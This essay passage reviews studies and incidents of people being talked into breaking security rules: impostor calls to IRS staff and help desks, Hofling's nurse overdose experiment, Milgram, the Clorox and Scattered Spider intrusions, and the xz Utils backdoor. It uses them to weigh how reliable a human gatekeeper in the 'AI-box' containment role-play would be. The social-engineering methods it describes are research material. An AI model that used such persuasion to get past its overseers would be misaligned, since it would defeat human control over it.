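Bullée (2017), an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, compares these results with a survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands. Only 3 per cent of the respondents thought they would hand their office key to a stranger, and none thought they would install software for an unknown caller. Among staff who had not been warned, 59 per cent actually handed over their key and 40 per cent installed the software.

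The comparison bears directly on the self-prediction claim because nearly everyone surveyed said they would refuse. If the people surveyed and the people visited were alike, 97 of every 100 would have said they would refuse to hand over the key, and 59 would have handed it over. At most 3 of those 59 could have expected to, so at least 56 would have wrongly predicted that they would refuse. The assurance "I would never give my key to a stranger" would then have been wrong about 58 per cent of the time, and an assurance about the software 40 per cent of the time. In the American experiments with unlocked phones, by contrast, more than a quarter of the people who imagined the request said they would comply.

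Bullée does not state how many people answered the survey, but a result of 3 per cent means there were at least 29, because one in 28 would round to 4. Even if only 29 people answered and none of them expected to install the software, the share of all such researchers expecting to do so is unlikely to be above 12 per cent, still far below 40.

A more serious question is whether the respondents resembled the people tested. The university's news item suggests that they were the same people, since it describes employees interviewed "before the experiments took place". Bullée describes them more broadly, as academic researchers in the Netherlands. Asking the same staff whether they would give their keys to a stranger would have warned them before the stranger came, so it is safer to assume that the two groups were different, as they were in the phone experiments.

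The question was also hypothetical, and its wording probably made the trick obvious. People who are asked whether they would hand a key to "a stranger", or install software after a cold call, picture a suspicious request and reject it. The employees at Twente met someone who seemed to be solving a problem for them. Many respondents may have been right that they would refuse a request they recognised as a trick, and wrong only in assuming they would recognise one. Bullée attributes part of the gap to optimism bias, the belief that misfortunes happen to other people.

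The Twente figures are good evidence that people are unreliable when they say they would resist deception. They are weaker evidence about a gatekeeper's assurance in the role-play, because the rules there allow no pretext. A survey answer is also not a commitment, and the respondents had no stake in whether their forecasts came true.

### Tax officials who had acknowledged the rule

American tax officials had something closer to an explicit commitment. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has had its staff phone IRS employees and pose as the agency's computer help desk. The caller asked the employee to help with a network problem by giving their login name and temporarily changing their password to one the caller suggested.

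IRS rules forbade employees to reveal a password to anyone, whatever that person's position, or to accept a new one unless it came in a sealed envelope. Employees had to acknowledge these rules before they got access to any system, and again every year. TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible to Social Engineering Techniques* (2005) reports that 71 of 100 employees still changed their password as a caller asked in August 2001, and 35 of 100 did in December 2004. The agency's Computer Security Awareness Week had run until 3 December 2004, so the later group had also had a recent reminder.

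The improvement did not last. When TIGTA repeated the test in 2007, 61 of 102 employees complied, according to InformationWeek's *Easily Tricked, IRS Employees Fail Password Audit*. Only eight of the 102 contacted the inspectors or the agency's security offices to check whether the call was genuine, CBS News reported in *Official: IRS Computer Security Is Lax*. Some of the variation between years may reflect which employees the inspectors called. For the 2004 test, they chose 100 by judgement, not at random, from about 68,000 with network access.

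The employees' explanations are more informative than the totals. In 2004 some did not know the rule, even though they had to acknowledge it every year, and others wanted to help as soon as they heard that the help desk was calling. Some doubted the caller, could not find his name in the agency's address book and changed their password anyway. Others hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead. After the inspectors revealed the test, some employees admitted they had known not to share their password. *IRS security still lax*, in Accounting Today, reports that in 2007 ten people reasoned that changing a password was not as bad as giving it out.

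An employee who knew the rule, suspected the caller and complied anyway is more like the gatekeeper in the role-play than anyone who clicked on a link about holiday policy. But the employee was still wrong, or at least unsure, about who was asking, and the request would have been fairly harmless if it had really come from the help desk. The managers' part also suggests that a second opinion offers little protection when the person giving it hears the same false story.

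### Why testers' own figures run higher

TIGTA's calls were part of a penetration test, an authorised attempt to get past an organisation's defences, including its people. Unusually, TIGTA and the Twente researchers published how many people they approached as well as how many gave in. Private firms also run such tests for clients, but their accounts are a poor guide to how often a particular person would yield. These accounts often give the impression that almost anyone will let a confident stranger in.

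One reason is that professional testers choose their targets. An article in Compact, a Dutch professional journal, describes a tester who stood at the entrance of a client's building and invited employees to take part in a survey about a Christmas event, with an iPod as a prize. He mostly approached younger women, because he thought they were less likely to be managers or IT staff, who would have known that no such survey existed. He and a colleague had also studied the online profiles of key people at the company so they could avoid them. Any success rate from this test would therefore apply only to the people the testers expected to be easiest to deceive.

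Testers can also try again, and each attempt raises the chance that at least one will succeed, as with phishing emails. A firm that rang five employees at each client could truthfully report that it had broken into two-thirds of its clients even though four out of five employees had refused. Results from social-engineering contests are also hard to convert into a success rate per call. In the one formerly held at DEF CON, a hacker convention, competitors telephoned companies in front of an audience and scored points for each piece of information they extracted. Firms that sell tests and training also have a commercial reason to publicise their successes rather than the cases in which a client's staff all refused.

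The success rate can be far lower when every attempt is counted. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues used an automatic dialler to call 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University. A recorded voice claimed to represent either the tax authorities or a university pay office, and asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. Somebody keyed in at least one digit on 148 of the numbers (4.93 per cent). After subtracting those who later said the call had not convinced them, Tu and colleagues estimate that they may have tricked 3.7 per cent.

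That is about a tenth of the rate in the Twente telephone experiment, but much of the difference comes from how the two studies counted attempts. Most of the Arizona calls reached only voicemail, whereas the Twente experiment counted only staff who were there to answer. A recording also cannot answer questions or reassure someone who hesitates. The pretext also mattered a lot, as it did with phishing emails. Across comparable scripts, a message about university pay possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, while one about taxes possibly tricked 3 of 600.

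A company that wants to know whether a determined criminal would get in can make its test realistic by choosing easy targets and trying repeatedly, as criminals do. The results then describe the weakest of many employees rather than any one gatekeeper.

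## Nurses told by telephone to break a medication rule

In 1966 the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling and four colleagues published an experiment in which a stranger telephoned nurses at work, said he was a doctor, and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. This request was dangerous even if the caller really was a doctor, whereas the tax officials who changed their passwords would have done little harm if their caller had really worked for the help desk.

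### The call from "Dr Smith"

The researchers called 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* recounts that the caller introduced himself as Dr Smith of the psychiatry department, whom none of the nurses had met. He asked each nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but Smith ordered 20 mg for a Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and promised to sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The pills were sugar, and an observer hidden on the ward stopped any nurse who set off towards the patient with them.

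The nurses had several reasons to refuse. The hospital did not allow them to give medicine on a telephone instruction, Astroten was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was above the limit on the box. They had no way of knowing that Smith was a doctor. Even so, 21 of the 22 went to give the drug, and only one asked who Smith was and why he was on the ward. With so few nurses, the underlying rate of compliance could be anywhere from 77 to 99.9 per cent.

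The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. Roughly half of the 21 had not noticed that the dose was too high, so they resemble the employees who clicked on a phishing email without looking closely. The other ten or so had noticed, but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. They are closer to the gatekeeper in the role-play, because they knew the limit and decided to exceed it. But they were wrong about who was asking, and they did not think they were endangering the patient. The split is only approximate. Nurses felt embarrassment and guilt afterwards, according to JoVE, a publisher of educational science videos, and some may have found it easier to say that they had missed the label.

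The rule on telephone orders was weaker in practice than on paper. The nurses said that doctors habitually gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. Smith's request was therefore fairly ordinary, and insisting on the rule would have been unusual. Hofling's result is good evidence that a rule fails when staff already break it routinely, but weaker evidence about rules they normally keep.

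### What other nurses said they would do

Hofling and colleagues also described the situation in writing to 33 people at another hospital and asked what they would do. All 21 student nurses and 10 of the 12 graduate nurses said they would refuse.

The graduates are the better comparison because the people Smith telephoned were working nurses. If the two groups were alike, 83 of every 100 nurses would have said they would refuse, but only about 5 would have done so. At least 78 of those 83, or 94 per cent, would have been wrong about what they would do, a higher share than among the Dutch academics who expected to keep their office keys.

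However, the calculation depends on 12 people in a different hospital who had nothing at stake and no impatient doctor on the telephone. They also had the dose and the rules in writing, whereas about half of the telephoned nurses had not noticed the dose. Like the Dutch academics, many respondents may have been wrong only in assuming that they would notice the problem.

### A familiar drug and colleagues to ask

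Eleven years later, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar experiment with a very different result. They had a caller telephone 18 hospital nurses and order an overdose of Valium, a sedative the nurses knew well. The caller gave the name of a doctor they knew, and the nurses could talk to their colleagues before acting. Only 2 of the 18 got ready to give the drug. That count is compatible with a true rate of 1 to 35 per cent, which does not overlap with the range for Hofling's nurses, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

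Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects, and who can interact naturally with other staff, will not give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it. This explanation combines two factors, knowledge of the harm and consultation. A third change, the use of a doctor's name that nurses could recognise, probably made refusal less likely, because it gave them less reason to doubt the caller. A drug in common use is also less suspicious than one missing from the stock list. Far more nurses refused the Valium order than the Astroten order, even though they had fewer formal grounds for refusing it.

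The two studies cannot show whether knowledge and consultation each help, because they tested only two of the four possible combinations. The table gives the compliance rates that four explanations would predict, using the observed rates of 95 and 11 per cent and ignoring any effect of the doctor's name.

| Explanation | Unfamiliar drug, alone (Hofling) | Familiar drug, alone | Unfamiliar drug, with colleagues | Familiar drug, with colleagues (Rank and Jacobson) |
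|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only knowledge of the drug protects | 95% | 11% | 95% | 11% |
| Only consultation protects | 95% | 95% | 11% | 11% |
| Either is enough | 95% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Both are necessary | 95% | 95% | 95% | 11% |

The explanations make different predictions only for the two middle columns, where there are no results. Telephoning a thousand nurses in each study would have made the outer columns more precise but left the middle ones empty. Customs in nursing may also have changed between the two studies, which would explain part of the difference between their results without either form of protection.

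In Hofling's questionnaire, 94 per cent of respondents said they would refuse, and in Rank and Jacobson's experiment 89 per cent of nurses did. The prediction was nearly right for these nurses, who knew the drug and had company, although it was badly wrong for Hofling's nurses, who were alone with an unfamiliar drug. This suggests that people's assurances about their own behaviour can be reasonably accurate for the situation they have in mind and worthless for another that sounds much the same when described.

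Even at the lower rate, relying on a single nurse to refuse is risky. If each nurse independently has a 2 in 18 chance of complying, an impostor who rings ten wards has a 69 per cent chance of reaching at least one who complies.

### Authority in the room

Smith was an impostor whom the nurses could not see. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, the best known on obedience, the person giving the orders was in the room and really was running the experiment. In the early 1960s Milgram recruited people for what he called a study of memory at Yale University. An experimenter in a grey lab coat told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The man was working with Milgram and the shocks were fake. He protested, in some versions demanded to be let out, and eventually fell silent. In the standard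 version, 65 per cent of participants went on to 450 volts, as Uzelac and Yang recount in *Obedience to Authority*.

The obedience rate ranged from zero to 92.5 per cent across Milgram's variations of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined data from 740 participants across 21 versions and found that 43.6 per cent gave the maximum shock. The experimenter's legitimacy, his distance from the participant and any pressure from other people to disobey all affected the result.

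The American psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped at 150 volts, when the other man first demands to be released. Most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had continued to the end. Burger also screened out vulnerable people and told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep their payment. Seventy per cent of his participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent version, a difference that chance could explain. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 Polish participants in one condition continued to 150 volts, in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*.

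Critics mostly dispute Milgram's explanation. He thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible. But his recordings show participants trembling, stuttering and stressing the correct answer to help the other man, which suggests that they still cared what happened to him. Uzelac and Yang favour "engaged followership", the idea that people continue because they believe in the scientific purpose. They cite evidence that participants responded better to appeals to science than to direct orders. But the evidence is mixed. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues told some people that their task would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. The neuroscience group continued for longer in two studies, but not in a third.

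Like the role-play's gatekeeper, and unlike Hofling's nurses, Milgram's participants knew who was asking and what he wanted. But they had not committed beforehand to refuse. They had volunteered to help the experimenter, and they approached the highest voltages in small steps.

Knowing about these results does not seem to make people expect more obedience from themselves. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues, in which 414 adults read an account of Milgram's experiment and predicted how far they would go. They expected much less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from others. The researchers told half of them Milgram's original obedience rate of 65 per cent, but this made no significant difference to their predictions for themselves.

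Medical simulations have tested what staff do when a real senior colleague seems to be wrong. In a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, a senior doctor working with the researchers gave an incorrect drug order to 48 teams practising the resuscitation of a child. Half of the teams followed it, so having colleagues present is not enough on its own to prevent such errors. The teams that followed the order tended to be those whose members challenged each other poorly.

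Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, tried to strengthen students' resolve beforehand. They asked some students to write about the harm a patient could suffer if they followed wrong instructions or failed to speak up, and how they would prevent it. The others wrote about a neutral topic, such as a summer holiday. Each student then assisted an actor playing a senior doctor, who kept trying to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin after it had become dangerous to continue. Of the 59 students, 38 challenged him directly, and the writing task had no significant effect.

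That is one of the few tests of whether a written resolve helps people resist an authority, and the result is discouraging. The test was weak, though, because with about 30 students in each group it could reliably have detected only a very large effect, of around 35 percentage points. All the students had also practised speaking up in a training exercise about two weeks earlier, which may have left little for the writing task to add.

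A sense of personal responsibility may matter more than a general intention to speak up. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses about orders they had thought could harm a patient. According to JoVE, nurses who had refused such an order felt more responsible for the outcome than those who had carried one out. But the nurses were answering from memory, and someone who has obeyed a harmful order has a motive to remember the doctor as responsible.

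### False police officers on the telephone

Hofling's observer stopped the nurses before anyone came to harm, but no observer was present when a similar deception spread through American restaurants in the 1990s and early 2000s. A man claiming to be a police officer would telephone a manager, say an employee was suspected of theft, and tell the manager to detain and search the employee. American news organisations counted about 70 such incidents in some 30 states.

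The best-documented call came to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004, and led to a lawsuit that the state's Court of Appeals decided in 2009. The caller told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old worker had stolen from a customer, and claimed to have the restaurant's manager on another line. Over about three hours, the assistant manager held the worker in an office, searched her, and brought in others to guard her. One of them assaulted her on the caller's instructions and later went to prison. A jury acquitted the man accused of making the call.

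Two people at the restaurant refused to do as the caller asked. The first, a cook, left, but the call continued. The second, a maintenance worker, raised objections that made the assistant manager suspicious. She telephoned the restaurant's manager, who had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer. Burger staged a refusal in some of his sessions, and it had as little effect as the cook's. Participants who watched another person stop were as likely to continue as those who saw no one stop.

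The 70 incidents can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many managers hung up on the caller. The Kentucky case is more useful because it shows how the deception ended. The caller had kept the assistant manager on the line and was her only source of information about the supposed investigation, until one question to someone outside the call exposed him.

If consultation did help Rank and Jacobson's nurses, that may be because a colleague can know what too much Valium does to a patient without relying on the caller. The tax officials' managers knew only the caller's false story. An organisation that wants staff to check unusual requests therefore has to give them someone who can verify the request independently, and has to accept that checking will sometimes delay a real doctor who is in a hurry.

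The AI-box protocol forbids the gatekeeper from consulting real people, but the gatekeeper knows what the danger is supposed to be. This position is like that of a nurse alone with a familiar drug. The second column of the table covers that case, and compliance there could be 11 or 95 per cent, depending on which explanation is right.

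## Help-desk staff who reset passwords for impostors

A company's help desk resets passwords for employees who cannot log in, so its agents can give a caller access to almost anyone's account. A caller posing as a locked-out employee does not need to sound authoritative, as Dr Smith and the false police officers did, because they are asking for the kind of help that agents give all day.

### Five calls about Clorox accounts

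The American household products company Clorox had paid Cognizant, an IT services company, for more than a decade to run its help desk. In July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant in California over calls the desk took on 11 August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* details the allegations, which no court has yet tested at trial.

Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's login details without first verifying who they were. From January 2023, agents were supposed to direct callers to MyID, a tool that checked their identity and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's username and their manager's name. Agents also had to email the employee and the manager about any reset. Clorox alleges that the head of Cognizant's help desk wrote "Educated the team" to confirm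 that staff had learned the updated procedure, according to the cybersecurity site CISO2CISO.

The caller claimed to be an employee who could not log in. By Clorox's account, an agent reset that employee's passwords for two systems, then reset the second login step, which usually relies on the employee's phone. In two more calls that day, the caller had some of these reset again and the phone number for login codes changed. Two further calls led to similar resets for a second employee, who worked in IT security and whose account gave the intruder privileged access to the network. Over the five calls, the help desk granted at least eight requests and refused none. Clorox alleges that nobody ever verified the caller's identity.

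Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours, but had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It claims $380 million in damages, about $49 million of it for repairing the damage and most of the rest for products it could not ship. It has reported receiving $100 million from insurers.

Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also calls Clorox's own security system "inept".

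The case is still open. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but allowed most of the suit to continue. The contract limited the damages Clorox could claim, except in cases of gross negligence. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note by the law firm Hunton on what appears to be the same ruling, says the court therefore declined to strike out the $380 million claim. At this stage a judge considers whether the allegations would support the claim if true, so the ruling does not establish that the agents did what Clorox says.

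If Clorox is right, the agents had an explicit commitment, but probably no one persuaded them to abandon it. Maxie Reynolds, a social-engineering specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, said that if the hackers only had to call and ask, this was negligence, not social engineering. She added that judging the case fairly would require the full transcripts, and Clorox had filed only partial ones.

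Five unchecked calls in a row suggest that agents rarely verified callers. If agents had verified nine callers in ten, and each call was independent of the others, the chance of five unchecked calls in a row would have been 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they had verified half of all callers, it would have been 1 in 32. The verification rule may therefore have been as weak here as the rule against telephone orders was in Hofling's hospital, or one careless agent may have taken several of the calls.

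That reasoning assumes the caller made only those five calls. If agents turned the caller away at other times, five successes would be less surprising. Clorox had no reason to describe such calls in its complaint, because each would have shown an agent following the rule.

### Casinos, retailers and London's transport authority

Journalists often attribute the Clorox intrusion to Scattered Spider, a name for a loose set of mostly young, English-speaking hackers, although SecurityWeek notes that nobody has confirmed the link. British prosecutors told a court that a cybersecurity firm had coined the name, and that it describes a pattern of behaviour more than a defined group, according to Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026).

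In September 2023, a month after the Clorox calls, hackers disrupted two Las Vegas casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. Caesars told the American markets regulator that the intruders had used social engineering on an outside company that provided its IT support. KTNV's *2023 cybersecurity incidents lead to Nevada Gaming Control Board changes* reports that MGM's chief executive put his company's costs at about $100 million and said that insurance covered them. The popular claim that a ten-minute call to the help desk was enough to break into MGM seems to have come from the hackers' side. It may be true, but hackers have a motive to make a break-in sound effortless.

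The British retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods reported intrusions in April and May 2025. Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders and expected to lose about £300 million in profit, while the Co-op lost the personal data of all 6.5 million members. In July, Marks & Spencer's chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had impersonated someone whose details they already had, and that their entry had also involved another company.

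That differs from what Clorox alleges. A caller who has collected an employee's details may be able to answer an agent's questions, so the agent could follow the procedure and still let the caller in. Clorox's backup questions, about a username and a manager's name, would offer little protection against such a caller. In 2025 the FBI and partner agencies updated an advisory on Scattered Spider to warn of callers who pose as employees and ask help desks for resets.

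The best-established case is the intrusion at Transport for London (TfL), because the two people responsible pleaded guilty. Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers, then 18 and 17, were in its network from 31 August to 3 September 2024. They had bought partial login details on criminal marketplaces and used social engineering to get the second login step reset. The National Crime Agency's *Two sentenced for hacking Transport for London* puts the losses and recovery costs at £29 million. All 27,000 employees had to have their passwords reset in person at an office. An impostor on the telephone could not have passed that check, but few organisations would accept the inconvenience every time someone forgot a password.

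A judge sentenced Jubair and Flowers to five and a half years each in July 2026. Jubair also faces charges in New Jersey, where prosecutors allege that he and others carried out 120 intrusions and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026). KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2025 that police had arrested both men over the attacks on the British retailers, but their convictions concern TfL and, in Flowers's case, two American healthcare organisations.

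American courts have sentenced five other men in a separate case. Realtid's *Flyttade telefonnummer till egna SIM-kort* reports that Noah Urban received ten years, the longest term, and Tyler Buchanan six. Their case mainly concerned text messages that led employees to fake login pages, so it provides little evidence about help desks. Police have arrested at least six people over the MGM intrusion. One of them, a teenager from Illinois, was still waiting in early 2026 to learn whether he would be charged as an adult.

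### Why an agent's suspicion stays low

An agent who assumes that callers are honest will nearly always be right. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 reset requests comes from an impostor. An agent who handles 50 requests a day for 220 working days a year will handle 11,000 in that year, about one of them from an impostor, and may never find out which one it was.

When impostors are rare, even a good clue leaves a caller unlikely to be one. Suppose that half of all impostors say they have lost access to both their password and their phone, but only 1 per cent of honest callers do. Among a million callers, 100 are impostors, and 50 of them tell this story, as do 9,999 of the 999,900 honest callers. The chance that someone who tells it is an impostor is 50 in 10,049, or about 0.5 per cent, so an agent who believes every such caller will be right about 199 times in 200.

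Several clues together are more informative. Suppose the same caller rings back for a second reset that day, and then asks to change the phone number for login codes. If each of these requests is ten times as common among impostors as among honest callers with the same history, the second reset raises the probability that the caller is an impostor to about 5 per cent, and the change of number raises it to 33 per cent. An agent who knew about all three requests would have good reason to check. But if a different agent answers each time, and the earlier resets are not on the screen, each agent will think the caller is very probably honest.

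The agent also has more to lose from checking a caller than from trusting one. Help desks commonly measure how quickly agents finish calls and how satisfied callers are. Asking for proof takes time and may annoy the caller, so it hurts the agent's results immediately. Suppose a check causes the agent 1 unit of trouble, being blamed for letting in an impostor causes 2,000, and one caller in 10,000 is an impostor. Skipping a check then causes an average of 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2 units of trouble, which is less than the 1 unit caused by checking.

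The calculation is different for the company. If an impostor who gets in does $1 million of damage on average, a small fraction of what Clorox says it lost, each unchecked reset costs the company an average of $100. A check that takes a minute or two costs much less. This may not be what happened at Cognizant, since Clorox alleges only that agents ignored clear instructions, and the reason is not yet known. But the example shows how people can stop following a rule they all know, even when nobody is especially careless.

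It also explains why Clorox's rule applied to every caller, not just suspicious ones. But a check that hardly ever catches anyone soon looks pointless to the agent making it. In the example, an agent who verifies everyone will delay about 10,000 honest people for each impostor. If the impostor hangs up, the agent doesn't learn that the check worked.

People can also become worse at noticing what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for particular objects, as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In 2018 Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found that people also detected malicious emails less reliably when such emails were rarer. Neither experiment involved telephone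 calls, but a help-desk agent listening for one impostor among thousands of callers has a comparable task.

None of this applies to the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment, who talks to only one party and knows it is trying to get out. If help desks fail because their staff aren't suspicious enough, those failures don't show how well a fully suspicious person would resist.

### Refused calls

Failed attempts are rarely reported, but the TfL case included some. A senior officer of the National Crime Agency said it took Jubair and Flowers "multiple attempts" to get the second login step reset, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *"Selfish Bravado" Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (2026). The officer did not say how many attempts they made or why the earlier ones failed. If, for example, they succeeded on the fourth attempt, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the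 chance of success per attempt would be 0.6 to 71 per cent.

Persistence works particularly well at a help desk, because a refused caller can ring again and may reach someone who doesn't know about the first call. If each agent independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving in, a caller who rings ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the desk freezes an account after two refused calls, the caller's chance on that account falls to 19 per cent, although the caller can start again with another employee's name. A lone gatekeeper is better protected in this respect than a large team that keeps poor records, because they remember every earlier attempt.

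Prosecutors' figures are not enough to calculate a success rate. KrebsOnSecurity's *'Scattered Spider' Member 'Tylerb' Pleads Guilty* (2026) reports that Buchanan admitted to a conspiracy that sent tens of thousands of phishing texts and broke into at least a dozen companies. Realtid gives the same number of companies but mentions only hundreds of texts. Prosecutors in New Jersey connect a texting campaign that summer with intrusions at more than 130 organisations. If 50,000 texts led to twelve intrusions, the rate would be 0.024 per cent, while 130 intrusions from 500 texts would make it 26 per cent, about a thousand times higher. Neither rate would be the share of people who yielded, because the hackers may have sent hundreds of texts to one company and needed only one reply.

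There is not even a rough count of the calls impostors have made to help desks, so their success rate can't be calculated. *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Get 5.5 Years Each* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the New Jersey charges cover 120 intrusions and that the Crown Prosecution Service believes the group carried out hundreds of attacks between 2022 and 2025, but neither figure shows how many calls failed. The tests at Twente and the IRS did count refusals, but in those tests the impostor called an employee and claimed to be technical support. Help-desk agents get calls from people who say they are employees, and get far more of them, so the rates from those tests may not apply.

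The successful attacks alone show that help desks at large, well-funded companies have let impostors in, that the resulting losses can reach hundreds of millions, and that attackers find the method worth repeating. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to redesign its help desk, because one success can cost so much. But inferring how well people in general can refuse a skilled impostor also requires knowing how often agents give in.

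New reporting rules are unlikely to show how many impostors help desks turn away. Nevada now requires casinos to report a cyber incident within 24 hours, and Norman has asked the British government to make more companies report ransomware attacks. Both measures should improve the count of successful intrusions, but a refused password request probably wouldn't qualify as an incident. Even if a help desk recorded every refusal, the total would be hard to use, because many of the people refused would be genuine employees who had forgotten the answer to a security question.

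The refusals that do become public tend to involve famous companies and new technology. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that an executive at the carmaker Ferrari had received messages apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a confidential acquisition, and then a phone call in a convincing imitation of Vigna's voice. The executive became suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. That year the advertising group WPP and the password-manager company LastPass also disclosed failed attempts to deceive staff by imitating their chief executives' voices.

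We cannot tell from these three cases how often such calls fail, because a company is more likely to publicise a foiled voice clone than an ordinary refusal. The Ferrari executive also knew the chief executive and could ask about something only the two of them would remember. Most help-desk agents answer calls from thousands of strangers, so they can only compare a caller's answers with a record that an impostor may also have seen.

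## The xz Utils maintainer and two years of pressure by email

An impostor who calls a help desk needs the agent's trust for only a few minutes. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of Lasse Collin, the volunteer who maintained xz Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems. Jia Tan then hid a backdoor in the software, a secret way into other people's computers. All known communication between the two was in writing.

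Xz Utils is open-source software, so anyone can read its code and propose changes, called patches. A maintainer decides which patches to accept and publishes new releases. Collin had designed the .xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and he maintained the tool as an unpaid hobby. But several large Linux systems loaded his code, through a chain of other programs, into the software that lets people log in to a server remotely.

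### How Collin came to share control

Much of the story is on the project's public mailing list. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), which the programmer Russ Cox compiled within days of the discovery, starts with a small, harmless patch that Jia Tan sent on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and Collin accepted the first of them early in 2022. In late April a newcomer, Jigar Kumar, began complaining that one of Jia Tan's patches had not yet been accepted, although Collin had already accepted four others. Another newcomer, Dennis Ens, joined in a month later.

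| 2022 | Messages to Collin | What Collin wrote about Jia Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | Kumar complains that patches wait for years | |
| 19 May | Ens asks whether anyone still maintains the Java version of xz | He "might have a bigger role in the future" |
| 27 May | Kumar complains that the patch is still waiting | |
| 7–8 June | Kumar writes that nothing will happen until there is a new maintainer | "Perhaps he will have a bigger role in the future, we'll see" |
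| 14 June | Kumar asks why Collin is delaying a change of maintainer | |
| 21–22 June | Ens suggests giving up one version of xz, and Kumar asks why Jia Tan can't add the patch himself | |
| 29 June | | He is "practically a co-maintainer already" |

In his reply of 8 June, Collin also said that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens answered that he was sorry, but that Collin should be aware of his own limits because "the community desires more".

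Collin shared control in stages. By the end of November he had named Jia Tan as a fellow maintainer in the project's documentation, and in December Jia Tan was adding changes to the code directly. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 2023, two months after Collin's last one before the attack. But Collin says on his page about the backdoor, written under his online name, Larhzu, that only he ever had access to the project's main website and its original code repository.

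Jia Tan did a lot of real work in return. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, analysed 1,020 changes to the code and 307 mailing-list messages. They found that Jia Tan contributed more to documentation and translations than to the program itself, answered users' questions and announced releases. Such jobs attract little scrutiny, and Collin had previously done them.

### The backdoor and its discovery

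Jia Tan published the first release containing the backdoor on 24 February 2024. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on an affected server without logging in. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious changes in the code, all from 2024. Jia Tan kept the part that activated the backdoor out of the public code and added it only to the package that users download. A maintainer assembles that package by hand, so the attack required the authority to make releases.

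The backdoor also had to get past the people who decide which software goes into each Linux system. In late March an account named Hans Jansen asked Debian, one of the largest, to adopt the newest xz release, and two other unknown accounts supported the request. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* reproduces the exchange. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian contributor, objected to outsiders making a large update and asked the person responsible for the package if he was still active and if he was well. The next day, one of the unknown accounts replied that fixing a bug mattered more than debating policy. Debian adopted the release that day, 27 March.

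On 28 March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, reported the backdoor to Debian. He had found it while investigating why remote logins were using an unusual amount of processing power. By then the backdoored releases had reached only test versions of the major Linux systems, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using them to break in. Freund had not been checking Jia Tan's work, and The Intercept (2024) describes his discovery as inadvertent.

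### How much the complaints mattered

Cox thinks someone probably invented the complaining accounts to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, and writes that "it worked". The order of the messages makes it less certain that the pressure worked. Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, nearly three weeks before anybody on the list called for a new maintainer. Kumar had already complained about the slow pace by then, so Collin was under some pressure. But on 29 June Collin told the list that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer or giving up the project entirely.

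His language became firmer over those six weeks, from "might" to "practically a co-maintainer already". Either the complaints or Jia Tan's help throughout that period could explain the change. Most of that help took place in emails that are not public, so, as with the AI-box games, outsiders can see the result but not the conversation that probably mattered most.

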